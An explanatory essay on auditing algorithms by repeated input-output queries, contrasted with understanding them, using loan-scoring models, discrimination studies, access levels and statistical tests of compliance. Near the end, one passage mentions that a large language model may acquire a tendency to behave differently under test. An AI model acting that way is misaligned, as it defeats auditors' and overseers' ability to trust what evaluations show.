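# Auditing algorithms by repeated input-output tests, and how this differs from understanding them

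## What is an input-output audit, and what is it to understand an algorithm?

In an input-output audit, the auditor runs an algorithm on chosen inputs, records the outputs and compares the results with a stated requirement. Nobody involved needs to know how the algorithm gets from an input to an output. Understanding an algorithm is different from auditing it, and a person can do either without the other.

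Take a lender that uses a computer to decide on loan applications. An algorithm is a well-defined procedure that takes in some values, the input, and gives back a value, the output. Here the input is an application and the output is a decision, "approve" or "decline". In the simplest case the lender's staff write the procedure themselves, as a table of points:

| Fact about the applicant | 0 points | Middle band | Top band |
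|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | under £20,000 | £20,000 to £40,000: 15 | over £40,000: 30 |
| Late payments in two years | two or more | one: 20 | none: 40 |
| Age of oldest account | under 2 years | 2 to 10 years: 15 | over 10 years: 30 |

The lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, has paid late once and opened an account twelve years ago scores 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 and gets the loan. One more late payment would lower the total to 45, and the lender would decline the application.

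The lender can also let a computer choose the points. A trained model is an algorithm whose numbers come from data: a learning procedure goes through records of past loans and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit what happened to those loans. (So machine learning involves at least two algorithms, as Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out: one does the learning, and the other is what comes out of it. Applicants only ever meet the product.) One standard method, logistic regression, gives the chance of repayment as

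$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the applicant falls into a given band and 0 otherwise, and each $b$ is a weight that the training has set. Rescale the weights, round them, and you have a points table again. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A neural network is a trained model too, but it passes the input through layer after layer of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. A large one can have billions of weights, and no table comes out at the end.

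### Audits and queries

A query is one input that the auditor sends to a system, together with the output that comes back. Suppose the law forbids the lender from treating men and women differently. The auditor can submit the 65-point application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and see whether the decision changes. Two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested are a matched pair.

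People also use the word "audit" for much more than input-output testing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their audits examine a whole organisation, including its records and claims, and involve interviews with its staff. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning of "algorithmic audit" and notes that talk of audits tends to run into talk of transparency, as though an audit could begin only once somebody had opened the system up. An input-output audit can begin without access to the system's internal workings.

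An input-output audit also differs from a review of old records. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them checked for bias every year. Cen and Alur explain that the city's rules call for data from the tool's past use and allow test data only when there is too little of that data. An auditor who can send queries can also find out how the tool would treat people who never applied and so don't appear in the past data.

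### Black boxes and the levels of access

Engineers tested devices this way long before anyone audited an algorithm. The historian Peter Galison traces the popularity of the term "black box" to wartime radar research at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. After the war the term passed into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby imagined an experimenter who flips the switches and pushes the buttons of a sealed device from an alien source, and records what happens. He called the resulting list of inputs and outputs the protocol, and argued that anything we can learn about a black box is only a re-coding of that list. Claude Shannon showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network produce the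 same outward behaviour, so input-output tests alone cannot determine which arrangement is inside.

In black-box software testing, the tester could usually read the code but chooses to run the program instead. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from software testing and computer security to classify the kinds of access an auditor might have to an AI system.

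With black-box access, the auditor of the loan model can only send queries and see outputs. Cen and Alur observe that anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has the same kind of access, and they compare it to being able to crash-test a car. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the repayment probability of 0.58 behind a "decline". White-box access is full access to the model's weights and internal activity, like being able to inspect every component of the car. Outside-the-box access, a term that Casper and colleagues introduced, is access to information about how people built the system and how they use it. For the loan model, this includes the records of past loans, the documentation, and the results of the lender's own tests. An auditor may have outside-the-box access with or without any of the other kinds.

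What counts as the inside of a system depends partly on where one draws its boundary. If the lender's system reports the probability to everyone, the probability is an output, and seeing it takes only black-box access. Authors also use the labels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, a grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts in force and the records of what an AI agent did, but none of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class most of that as outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics* also counts training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues do not. A reader therefore learns little from the term "grey-box audit" until the auditor lists what was available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models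 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, avoid some of this confusion by grading access to the model, information about the model and time for the work separately. Most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues, and whether that is enough is disputed.

### Auditability

Auditability is the degree to which people can check a system's behaviour by running it on chosen cases. For a lender's system, it depends on whether auditors can submit invented applications, whether the terms of use allow this, how much each query costs, and how many queries the lender will accept per day. It also depends on the requirement, which has to concern behaviour. An auditor can use queries to test the requirement "The decision must not change with the applicant's name", but not "The lender must have built the model in good faith", because, as Cen and Alur note, black-box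 audits cannot show what developers intended.

Auditability does not depend on anyone understanding the model. An auditor who teaches logistic regression may choose better queries than one who has never heard of it, but both will get the same "decline" for the same application. Some definitions blur the distinction between auditing and understanding. The *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* describes auditability as letting interested third parties "probe, understand, and review" an algorithm's behaviour, through documentation, suitable programming interfaces and permissive terms of use. The interface and terms of use make probing possible, but a system can offer an excellent interface without helping anyone understand it.

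### Understanding, and three abilities that go under its name

Understandability is the degree to which a person can grasp how a system reaches its outputs and predict what it will do. It therefore depends on the person as well as the system. Creel quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter. The statistician who fitted the loan formula can understand it even if the applicant does not, and an evening's lesson could make the same formula understandable to the applicant.

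When people say they understand an algorithm, they may be claiming any of three abilities. One is to predict an output without running the system. Lipton's strict version of this is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, "in *reasonable* time", step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The points table passes easily. How much else passes depends on what counts as reasonable. Lipton concedes that this is subjective, though human patience is limited enough that the ambiguity may not matter much. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails, and a compact neural network might be easier to step through. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree twenty questions deep has about a million endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but sorting any one applicant takes only twenty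 questions. A clerk could therefore work out each case correctly without having a picture of the whole tree.

Researchers still use the notion of simulatability, and some have tried to measure it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by showing people formulas, asking multiple-choice questions about the outputs and counting the correct answers. That paper also notes that no agreed protocol exists for such measurements, so how far to trust a claim that people can simulate a model depends on the test used.

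Another ability is to trace how the algorithm produced an output. The nearest idea in Lipton is decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. In the points table, the entry "one late payment: 20 points" has such an explanation. But intuitive weights can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A person who concludes from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu has traced the calculation correctly but misinterpreted the weight.

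Tracing also has layers. Creel separates knowing which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a given run on given hardware and data. The distinction matters to a rejected loan applicant, because the code may misapply a sound rule, or someone may have typed the income wrong. One can examine a calculation after it has finished, so tracing need not happen at the machine's speed. That is why the ability to trace decisions doesn't always come with the ability to predict them. An engineer with a complete log may be able to reconstruct yesterday's refusal but not say what the model will do tomorrow, while a loan officer who has watched ten thousand decisions may guess the next one well without knowing the formula.

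The remaining ability is to give a reason that justifies the output. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider someone who asks why the bank refused a loan and is told that the algorithm's output was "no". That answer is true and is a reason of a sort, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" does to a child who wants more candy. Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation need only be approximately true, but it must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way.

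Justifying a decision requires more than that, because the reason given must be both a good one and the one the decision was actually based on. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, since those patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. One could predict the model's output for an asthmatic patient and trace it to the weight on asthma, but asthma would still be a bad reason to give that patient less care. Lipton also mentions admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" concealed racial or gender discrimination, so the stated reasons sounded good but had little to do with the decisions.

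### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity has become standard. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises it, a system can be opaque because its developers conceal its components, because the user lacks the technical knowledge to interpret it, or because its calculations do not fit the forms of human reasoning. This mismatch arises because machine learning, unlike human reasoning, optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once.

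Burrell separated these forms of opacity because they call for different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). If the lender keeps the points table secret, publishing it solves the problem. If the applicant cannot read a logistic formula, a patient explanation or a hired expert may be enough. Neither remedy helps much with a network of a billion weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people competent to understand such a system in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many nodes and connections for anyone to go through.

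An auditor can still query a system that is very large or whose mathematics they don't understand. Secrecy prevents an input-output audit only if the owner withholds use of the system as well as its contents.

### How the two properties come apart

Suppose the lender puts the points table on its website, with a form in which anyone may try out an application. This system is both auditable and understandable. Three facts with three bands each make 27 combinations, so an auditor can check every one of them in an afternoon, and an applicant can do the same with a pencil. (Working the table by hand is itself a way of running it, which is worth remembering when someone claims that one must run an algorithm to know what it does.)

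Suppose the lender replaces the table with a large neural network but keeps the form open. An auditor can send ten thousand matched pairs of applications overnight and report how often changing the name changed the decision. The system is about as open to testing as before, although nobody could test every possible input. But the ten thousand results may not explain why the network declined a particular applicant. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, but the network's size would still make it hard to understand.

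A housing office that lends deposits is the reverse case. It lends to anyone who has lived in the district for two years and has no unpaid debt to the office. An applicant can predict the result, trace how it was reached and probably accept the reason. However, the office takes only real applications and refuses test cases, so outsiders cannot test whether its clerks follow the rule. Everybody understands the written rule, but the clerks may act differently. If the office released its past decisions, an auditor could look for departures from the rule, but only among the applications the office happened to receive.

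Finally, imagine a committee that meets in private, gives no reasons and considers no hypothetical applicants. Outsiders have no rule to read and no way to run repeated tests. A rejected applicant has only one input, the application, and one output, the rejection, and cannot tell from them which fact about the application mattered.

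## Why can an algorithm be tested in ways a human decision-maker cannot?

When a woman sues over a job she did not get, the court can question the hiring committee, read any surviving memos and compare the firm's past decisions. It cannot give the same committee the same application under a man's name and see whether the decision changes. If an algorithm made the decision, the court can run almost exactly that test. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that this ought to make discrimination easier to prove.

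"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms", written by a computer scientist, two economists and a legal scholar, focuses on American law and on screening decisions, which select people from a pool based on a prediction, such as how much they will sell or whether they will turn up in court. The law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Some statutes also restrict disparate impact, where a rule applies to everyone but falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. A gap in hiring rates does not prove either, so someone has to find out what caused it.

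### The argument, step by step

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. One must run it.
2. Proving discrimination doesn't require reading the code. It requires tracing a gap to its source, and one can do that by examining the data that went into the algorithm and experimenting with what comes out.
3. A stored algorithm allows such experiments. One can take a rejected candidate, change one feature, run the algorithm again and compare.
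4. Nobody can do this with a person. People who discriminate may lie about it, and honest people may not know what moved them.
5. So if the law makes firms store their algorithms and training data and open them to examination, discrimination by algorithm will be easier to prove than discrimination by people.

The conclusion depends on such rules. Without them, the authors warn, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) restated the case a year later in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, emphasizing that an algorithm's builders must specify things that a human decision-maker can leave vague, and that an investigator can then probe what they specified.

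Rerunning the lender's loan model with one feature changed shows how that feature affects the decision, because everything else stays the same. The first application has no effect on how the model processes the second. With a committee, the first application could influence how it judges the second, and nobody can return the committee to its earlier state.

A rerun can also miss a disparity, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still use something correlated with it, such as neighbourhood or high school. If an auditor then changes only the race on the form, the output will stay the same, however large the group gap (the difference between the two groups' average outputs).

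### Asking people for their reasons

The premise about people rests on psychology experiments reviewed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, people did a learning task while receiving electric shocks and then had to repeat it. Those given only a flimsy reason for continuing learned faster the second time and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as though the shocks hurt less. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than the others. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

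Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour mostly from general theories about what causes what. These explanations are right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this account, a hiring manager who thinks a name is an absurd reason to reject anyone would sincerely deny that the name mattered, whether or not it did.

It is less clear how much the 1977 paper can support. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called its legacy mixed because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but no experimental research programme was continuing the work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the 1977 paper's best-known study, in which shoppers chose among identical stockings and gave reasons unrelated to the stockings'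 position, which seemed to influence their choice. According to the article, sceptics confuse the decision process with the psychological causes of that process, and only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may defend introspection, but it does little to help a court that wants to know whether the applicant's sex was a cause, since the article does not expect introspection to reveal causes.

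### Sending employers invented applicants

Economists get round the problem of asking by running correspondence studies, in which they answer real job advertisements with invented applicants and count who hears back. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. (Mullainathan also co-wrote the argument above.) For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job. They randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, to one résumé in each pair and a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, to the other.

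Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials also raised the rate less for African-American names, from 6.2% for the weaker résumés to 6.7% for the stronger ones, compared with a rise from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names.

Because the names were assigned at random, the name is the only systematic difference between the two groups of résumés. But no employer received the same résumé under two names. Even the two stronger résumés sent to a given firm described people with different careers, so if the firm called only one, the name may or may not have been the reason. At 83% of the advertisements nobody got a call, so we learn almost nothing about how those employers treat names. White applicants did better at 111 advertisements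 and African-American applicants did better at 46. Few people would conclude that all 46 of those employers discriminated against white applicants. Some of those results must be due to chance, and so must some of the 111.

Bertrand and Mullainathan list other limits of their study. They counted calls for interviews, not job offers or wages. They signaled race through names, which some employers may not have noticed or connected with race. They also used newspaper advertisements, which are only one way of finding work.

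With enough applications, researchers can measure discrimination at individual companies as well as across a market. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 84,000 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms. They aimed for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and waited a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice.

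Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong for about one in twenty of the firms it identifies.

This took up to a thousand applications per firm, and conditions changed during the experiment. The pandemic stopped it for months, 13% of the jobs closed before all eight applications had gone out, and overall contact rates rose and fell with the labour market. Even then, each firm's result covers hiring staff all over the country. Kline and colleagues estimate that there was discrimination in at least 20% of the sampled jobs at the 23 firms, but they note that they cannot tell from their analysis which policies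 or practices produced the pattern.

### Why one employer is so hard to test

In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) asked what such experiments can establish about a single job. They define a job as discriminatory if the employer's chance of calling back a white applicant, $p_w$, differs from its chance of calling back a Black applicant, $p_b$. Here, each chance is the callback rate that would emerge if someone sent that job a large number of applications.

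A researcher can't test a human employer by sending hundreds of applications, because they would probably overwhelm the employer and change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Even a handful can interfere with each other, since an employer might ring the first good candidate and ignore everyone after that.

Four applications settle very little. Suppose an employer receives two with white names and two with Black names, all equally good, and calls back two people. An employer who pays no attention to names will still pick exactly the two white-named applicants with probability

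$$\frac{\binom{2}{2}\binom{2}{0}}{\binom{4}{2}} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

That is far too often to support an accusation on its own. Yet in data from a later résumé experiment, Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern discriminated. They could be more confident because the pattern appeared among the other employers in the sample more often than chance would explain, so the judgment about one employer depends partly on how others behave. They also calculated that with ten applications per job, a regulator who wanted to accuse fewer than 0.2% of the innocent employers would catch only 7–10% of the discriminating ones.

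Courts may not accept that kind of reasoning anyway. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that the death penalty was relatively more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court wanted proof of discrimination in his particular case. An auditor can rerun the lender's loan model on a particular application, and can test the "large number of applications" in the definition above overnight.

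Human decisions can also be audited using records of what people decided, but the results depend heavily on the method. A common method, the outcome test, compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be justified, such as how often police searches find something. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) applied the standard outcome test to police stops in California. It indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large law-enforcement agencies, which made them doubt its results for many of the other agencies too. Their own test also accounts for how often officers search people in each group, and with it they found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), offers a measure, for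 both human and algorithmic decisions, of the advantages one group has over similarly qualified members of another, regardless of intent.

Researchers can test a human decision-maker with invented cases, but only to a limited extent. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such experiments are "impossible with humans", which is not quite right, since they cite a study in which doctors received equivalent patient histories and recommended a heart procedure less often for women and minority patients. But a person remembers the first case when the second arrives, gets tired, may guess what the researcher is after, and could not feasibly judge ten thousand matched pairs.

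### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms in machine learning: the trainer, which learns, and the screener, which scores applicants. An auditor can establish that the screener ranks women lower than men by querying it. To find out why, the auditor usually has to look at what people fed into the trainer.

People choose the outcome that the trainer learns to predict. A police department that wants "good officers" has to choose how to measure them. If it uses the number of arrests, it will get recruits who make arrests and may pass over those who get on well with residents. If a firm tells the trainer to predict whom its managers would have hired, the screener will reproduce any bias in the managers' past decisions.

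People also choose the data. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager feels threatened by competent women, so the only women he hires are those who interviewed badly. If interview performance reflects ability to some degree, his records will understate how well women do the job compared with men who look the same on paper. A trainer could summarise those records perfectly and still produce a screener that underrates women. Someone who only queries the screener will see low scores for women but not the interviews that help explain them.

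The authors' appendix turns this into an equation. Let $x$ be a complete description of an applicant, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the shares of the advantaged and the disadvantaged group that fit that description. For any score $v$, the gap between the groups' averages is

$$D(v) = \sum_x [p(x) - q(x)]\,v(x).$$

Now let $f$ be the applicant's true productivity and $g$ the outcome that the firm decided to measure. The firm doesn't record everything about an applicant, only a reduced description $r(x)$. Let $h$ be the rule that the firm would like to apply to that description, and $t$ the rule that it actually gets from its training data. (The symbol $\circ$ means that one applies $r$ and then the rule.) Then

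$$D(t \circ r) = D(f) + [D(g) - D(f)] + [D(h \circ r) - D(g)] + [D(t \circ r) - D(h \circ r)].$$

The gap between two groups' average scores is the real difference between them plus whatever the firm added through its choice of outcome, its choice of inputs and its training procedure. Suppose a data-entry firm scores applicants out of 100, and men's true output is 1 point higher than women's on average. The firm measures hours at the desk instead of output, which makes the gap 5 points. Leaving out some relevant facts raises it to 6, and training on a small sample raises it to 8. An auditor can measure the 8-point gap by running a representative set of applicants through the screener, but has to know that the firm chose hours to find that this choice added 4 of those points.

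The equation always holds, because everything on the right cancels except $D(t \circ r)$, but nobody can fill in all its terms without knowing the true productivity of every applicant, which nobody does. An auditor can still check how large the gap would have been if the firm had used another outcome it has on file, and how the training sample differs from the firm's full pool of past applicants. A third party can also retrain from the same data, and if its predictions are much more accurate, the firm was careless or was hiding something. Another test is to give the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group and see whether the resulting screener still prefers white applicants. This is also an input-output audit, but each input is a dataset and each output is a screener.

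All of this requires outside-the-box access, at least to the training data and records of the builders' choices. According to Cen and Alur, an auditor can attribute the result of a query to the system with certainty, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive, which is a reason not to rely on such material alone. For example, a design document might describe a screener that the firm never used.

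### Does one really have to run it?

Kleinberg and colleagues call it "a mathematical impossibility" to determine from the code what an algorithm will do, citing a textbook on the theory of computation and a law review article. The relevant theorems are by Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and Henry Rice, who later extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

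But these theorems only rule out a single method that would work for all programs. They don't imply that any particular program is impossible to understand by reading its code, and a program that only prints "decline" clearly can be understood that way. Running a program doesn't solve Turing's problem either, since someone who runs a program that never stops will wait forever without finding out that it never stops.

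Loan models always finish their calculations. The points table takes three look-ups and two additions, and an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of calculations for each applicant. If the number of possible applications is finite, trying them all would in principle settle any question about the model's decisions. Computability theory therefore doesn't rule out a complete test, but the number of applications can make one impractical. An application with 300 yes-or-no facts can take $2^{300}$ forms, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

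For small models, reading the formula can even reveal more than running tests. If a logistic regression gives sex a weight of zero and sex enters nowhere else, the formula shows that changing sex can never change the score for any possible applicant. Large language models are mostly like the loan models in that they are guaranteed to finish, because each fragment of text takes a fixed amount of calculation and the answer's length is limited. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, comes closer to what Turing had in mind.

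So "one must run it" is good practical advice for large models, but it is wrong as a theorem about loan models. The rest of the argument requires only that running the model be possible and easy, which it usually is when the owner allows it.

### Which systems the argument fits

Kleinberg and colleagues restrict their framework to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are "fixed, stored objects". That excludes web search and online advertising, where new data keep arriving and the trainer keeps producing new screeners. An auditor can query today's version of such a system, but the version that rejected someone last month may no longer exist. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the law could require companies to keep the necessary records. They admit the cost could be large, but point out that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms record every transaction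 in the $400 trillion swaps market.

Ownership can also make testing harder, because public agencies often buy their algorithms from companies that don't want to reveal how the products work. Where an official can overrule the algorithm, the records may show each time this happened, but the official's reasons are as hard to establish as any other person's.

The paper also says that the training algorithm has "no ulterior motives or hidden agenda". This is fair for logistic regression, decision trees and other models that predict one recorded outcome, because the algorithm only reduces a stated error on a stored dataset. The people who build it can have hidden motives, however, and the paper accepts that one of them could hide a line in the code that marks down every female applicant.

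A clear statement of the algorithm's objective is less reassuring when the system is a large language model. Developers train such models in several stages and towards several targets, including people's ratings of the answers, and the resulting models can write, plan and use other software. The training procedure still has no motives. But a model can pick up tendencies that its developers never wrote into any objective, possibly including a tendency to behave differently under test, so knowing the objective is no longer enough to establish what the model will do. Kleinberg and colleagues make no claim about such systems, and they write in a footnote that other kinds of algorithms "will require an independent analysis".

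## How is an audit by repeated queries carried out?

To audit a system with queries, an auditor first states the requirement so that outputs can either meet or violate it. The auditor then chooses test cases, runs them, compares the outputs, decides whether the system complies, and reports the result.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, carried out most of these steps without help from the companies. Sweeney, a Harvard professor, had searched for her name and seen an ad asking whether she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record for her. She tested the hypothesis that such ads appear equally often whichever race a name suggests. She collected the full names of 2,184 real people whose first names had been given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. In the autumn of 2012, she searched for each name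 on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried ads from Google, and cleared the browser's cookies before every search.

On Reuters.com, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for the Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest" (291 of 488), compared with 48% for the white-identifying names (308 of 638). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries. On Google.com, 92% of its ads for the Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for the white-identifying names.

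Sweeney compared two groups of names, so anything else that differed between the groups could have contributed. The surnames differed, for example, and Instant Checkmate maintained that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames. Her results also don't establish the cause. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) points out that Google may have targeted the names deliberately, or that users may have been more likely to search for Black names and then click on sites that mentioned arrests.

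### Turning the requirement into a number

Sweeney tested whether two rates were equal. A regulator will usually allow some difference and has to say how much. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function $g$ that assigns a number to a model $f$, and the model complies if

$$g(f) \le 0.$$

For a limit on the group gap,

$$g(f) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid G_2]\,\big| - \eta.$$

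Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the model approves application $x$ and 0 if it declines, so each $\mathbb{E}$ is the approval rate for one group. The largest gap allowed is $\eta$. If the lender's model approves 54% of one group and 46% of the other, and the limit is 5 percentage points, then $g(f) = 0.08 - 0.05 = 0.03$ and the model doesn't comply.

For a limit on the maximum loss,

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S}\, \ell(f(x), x) - \eta,$$

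where $S$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers and $\ell$ scores how bad the output is. For a chatbot, the loss might be how toxic its answer is.

One strange decision barely affects the group gap, because the gap depends on averages. Maximum loss depends on the worst case, so a single answer above the limit shows that the algorithm exceeds it. Acceptable answers on a thousand inputs don't show that the algorithm stays within the limit, unless those are all the inputs in $S$.

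Cen and Alur also express as a formula the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. For any two applications $x$ and $x'$, the difference between the outputs, $D(f(x), f(x'))$, must be at most $L\,d(x, x')$, where $d$ measures how different the applications are and $L$ is a constant. If we decide that a change of name makes no difference, $d$ is zero for a matched pair, and both versions must get the same output.

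Somebody has to choose the groups, the population and the limit, and these choices can determine whether a model passes. Many American audits use the ratio between the groups' approval rates instead of the gap, and treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. The lender's model would pass that test, because 46 divided by 54 is 85%, although it fails the 5-point limit. A model that approved 10% of one group and 7% of the other would fail the ratio test, at 70%, but pass the 5-point limit, with a gap of 3 points.

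### Who has to prove what

An auditor can rarely calculate $g(f)$ exactly, because it depends on more cases than anyone can run. Cen and Alur therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if there is strong evidence against it. The auditor can presume that the system complies,

$$H_0: g(f) \le 0,$$

or that it doesn't,

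$$H_0: g(f) > 0.$$

If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor must prove a violation. The lender then has little reason to hand over data, since the presumption holds if the evidence is weak. If the auditor presumes a violation, the lender must provide enough evidence to overturn that presumption. Cen and Alur compare this with presumptions in law and argue that the choice of null hypothesis should reflect who ought to bear the burden of proof.

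An auditor who presumes compliance and finds no significant violation hasn't proved that the system complies, because the audit may have been too small to detect a violation. If changing the name alters the decision for 7 in every 100 applications, an auditor who sends ten matched pairs will see no change about half the time ($0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$). A significance test can reject the null hypothesis but can never confirm it. New York City's hiring-tool law requires a "statistically significant" audit, but it is unclear what this means, because if the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce a significant result.

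Very large samples cause the opposite problem. As Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out, a test for zero difference will eventually flag any gap at all, even a trivial one. They recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two medicines have nearly the same effect. If $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\delta$ is the limit, the hypotheses are

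$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta, \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta.$$

The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, so a system whose gap is right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The system passes if the whole interval is within the limits and fails if the whole interval is outside them. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

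How strict the test should be also depends on how its result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the priority is avoiding false accusations, from screening, where it is more important to catch gaps just emerging near the limit.

### Choosing the cases

Past records show how a system treated real people, but the people in different groups usually differ in other ways too. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and if a 3 was enough, the groups were about equal. The estimates were imprecise,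 and even exact ones would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or that group's applicants were better qualified.

The natural way to estimate the group gap is to use a random sample from the population the requirement covers. An auditor who samples applicants in London, for example, has estimated the gap only for London. Real differences between the groups remain in a random sample, so the auditor can use it to estimate the size of the gap but not to tell which facts about the applicants produced it.

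Matched pairs remove those differences. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and other clues. They tested these on eight language models, which generally rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers had intended. This check matters because a model that missed the clues would seem to treat everyone alike.

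An auditor can also choose each query based on earlier answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an auditor who picks a new subgroup at every step while looking for one in which the system fails. This suits worst-case requirements, but the auditor can't estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use simply by counting the failures found this way.

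### A worked example

Suppose an auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 applications to the lender and sends each one to its neural network twice, once under name A and once under name B. Nothing else changes, and the network always gives the same output for the same input. These are the results:

| | Approved under name B | Declined under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under name A | 412 | 49 |
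| Declined under name A | 19 | 520 |

The network approved 461 of the 1,000 applications under name A (46.1%) and 431 under name B (43.1%). The two decisions differed in 68 pairs, with 49 approved only under name A and 19 only under name B. These pairs account for the entire gap of 3 percentage points, since $(49 - 19)/1000 = 0.03$.

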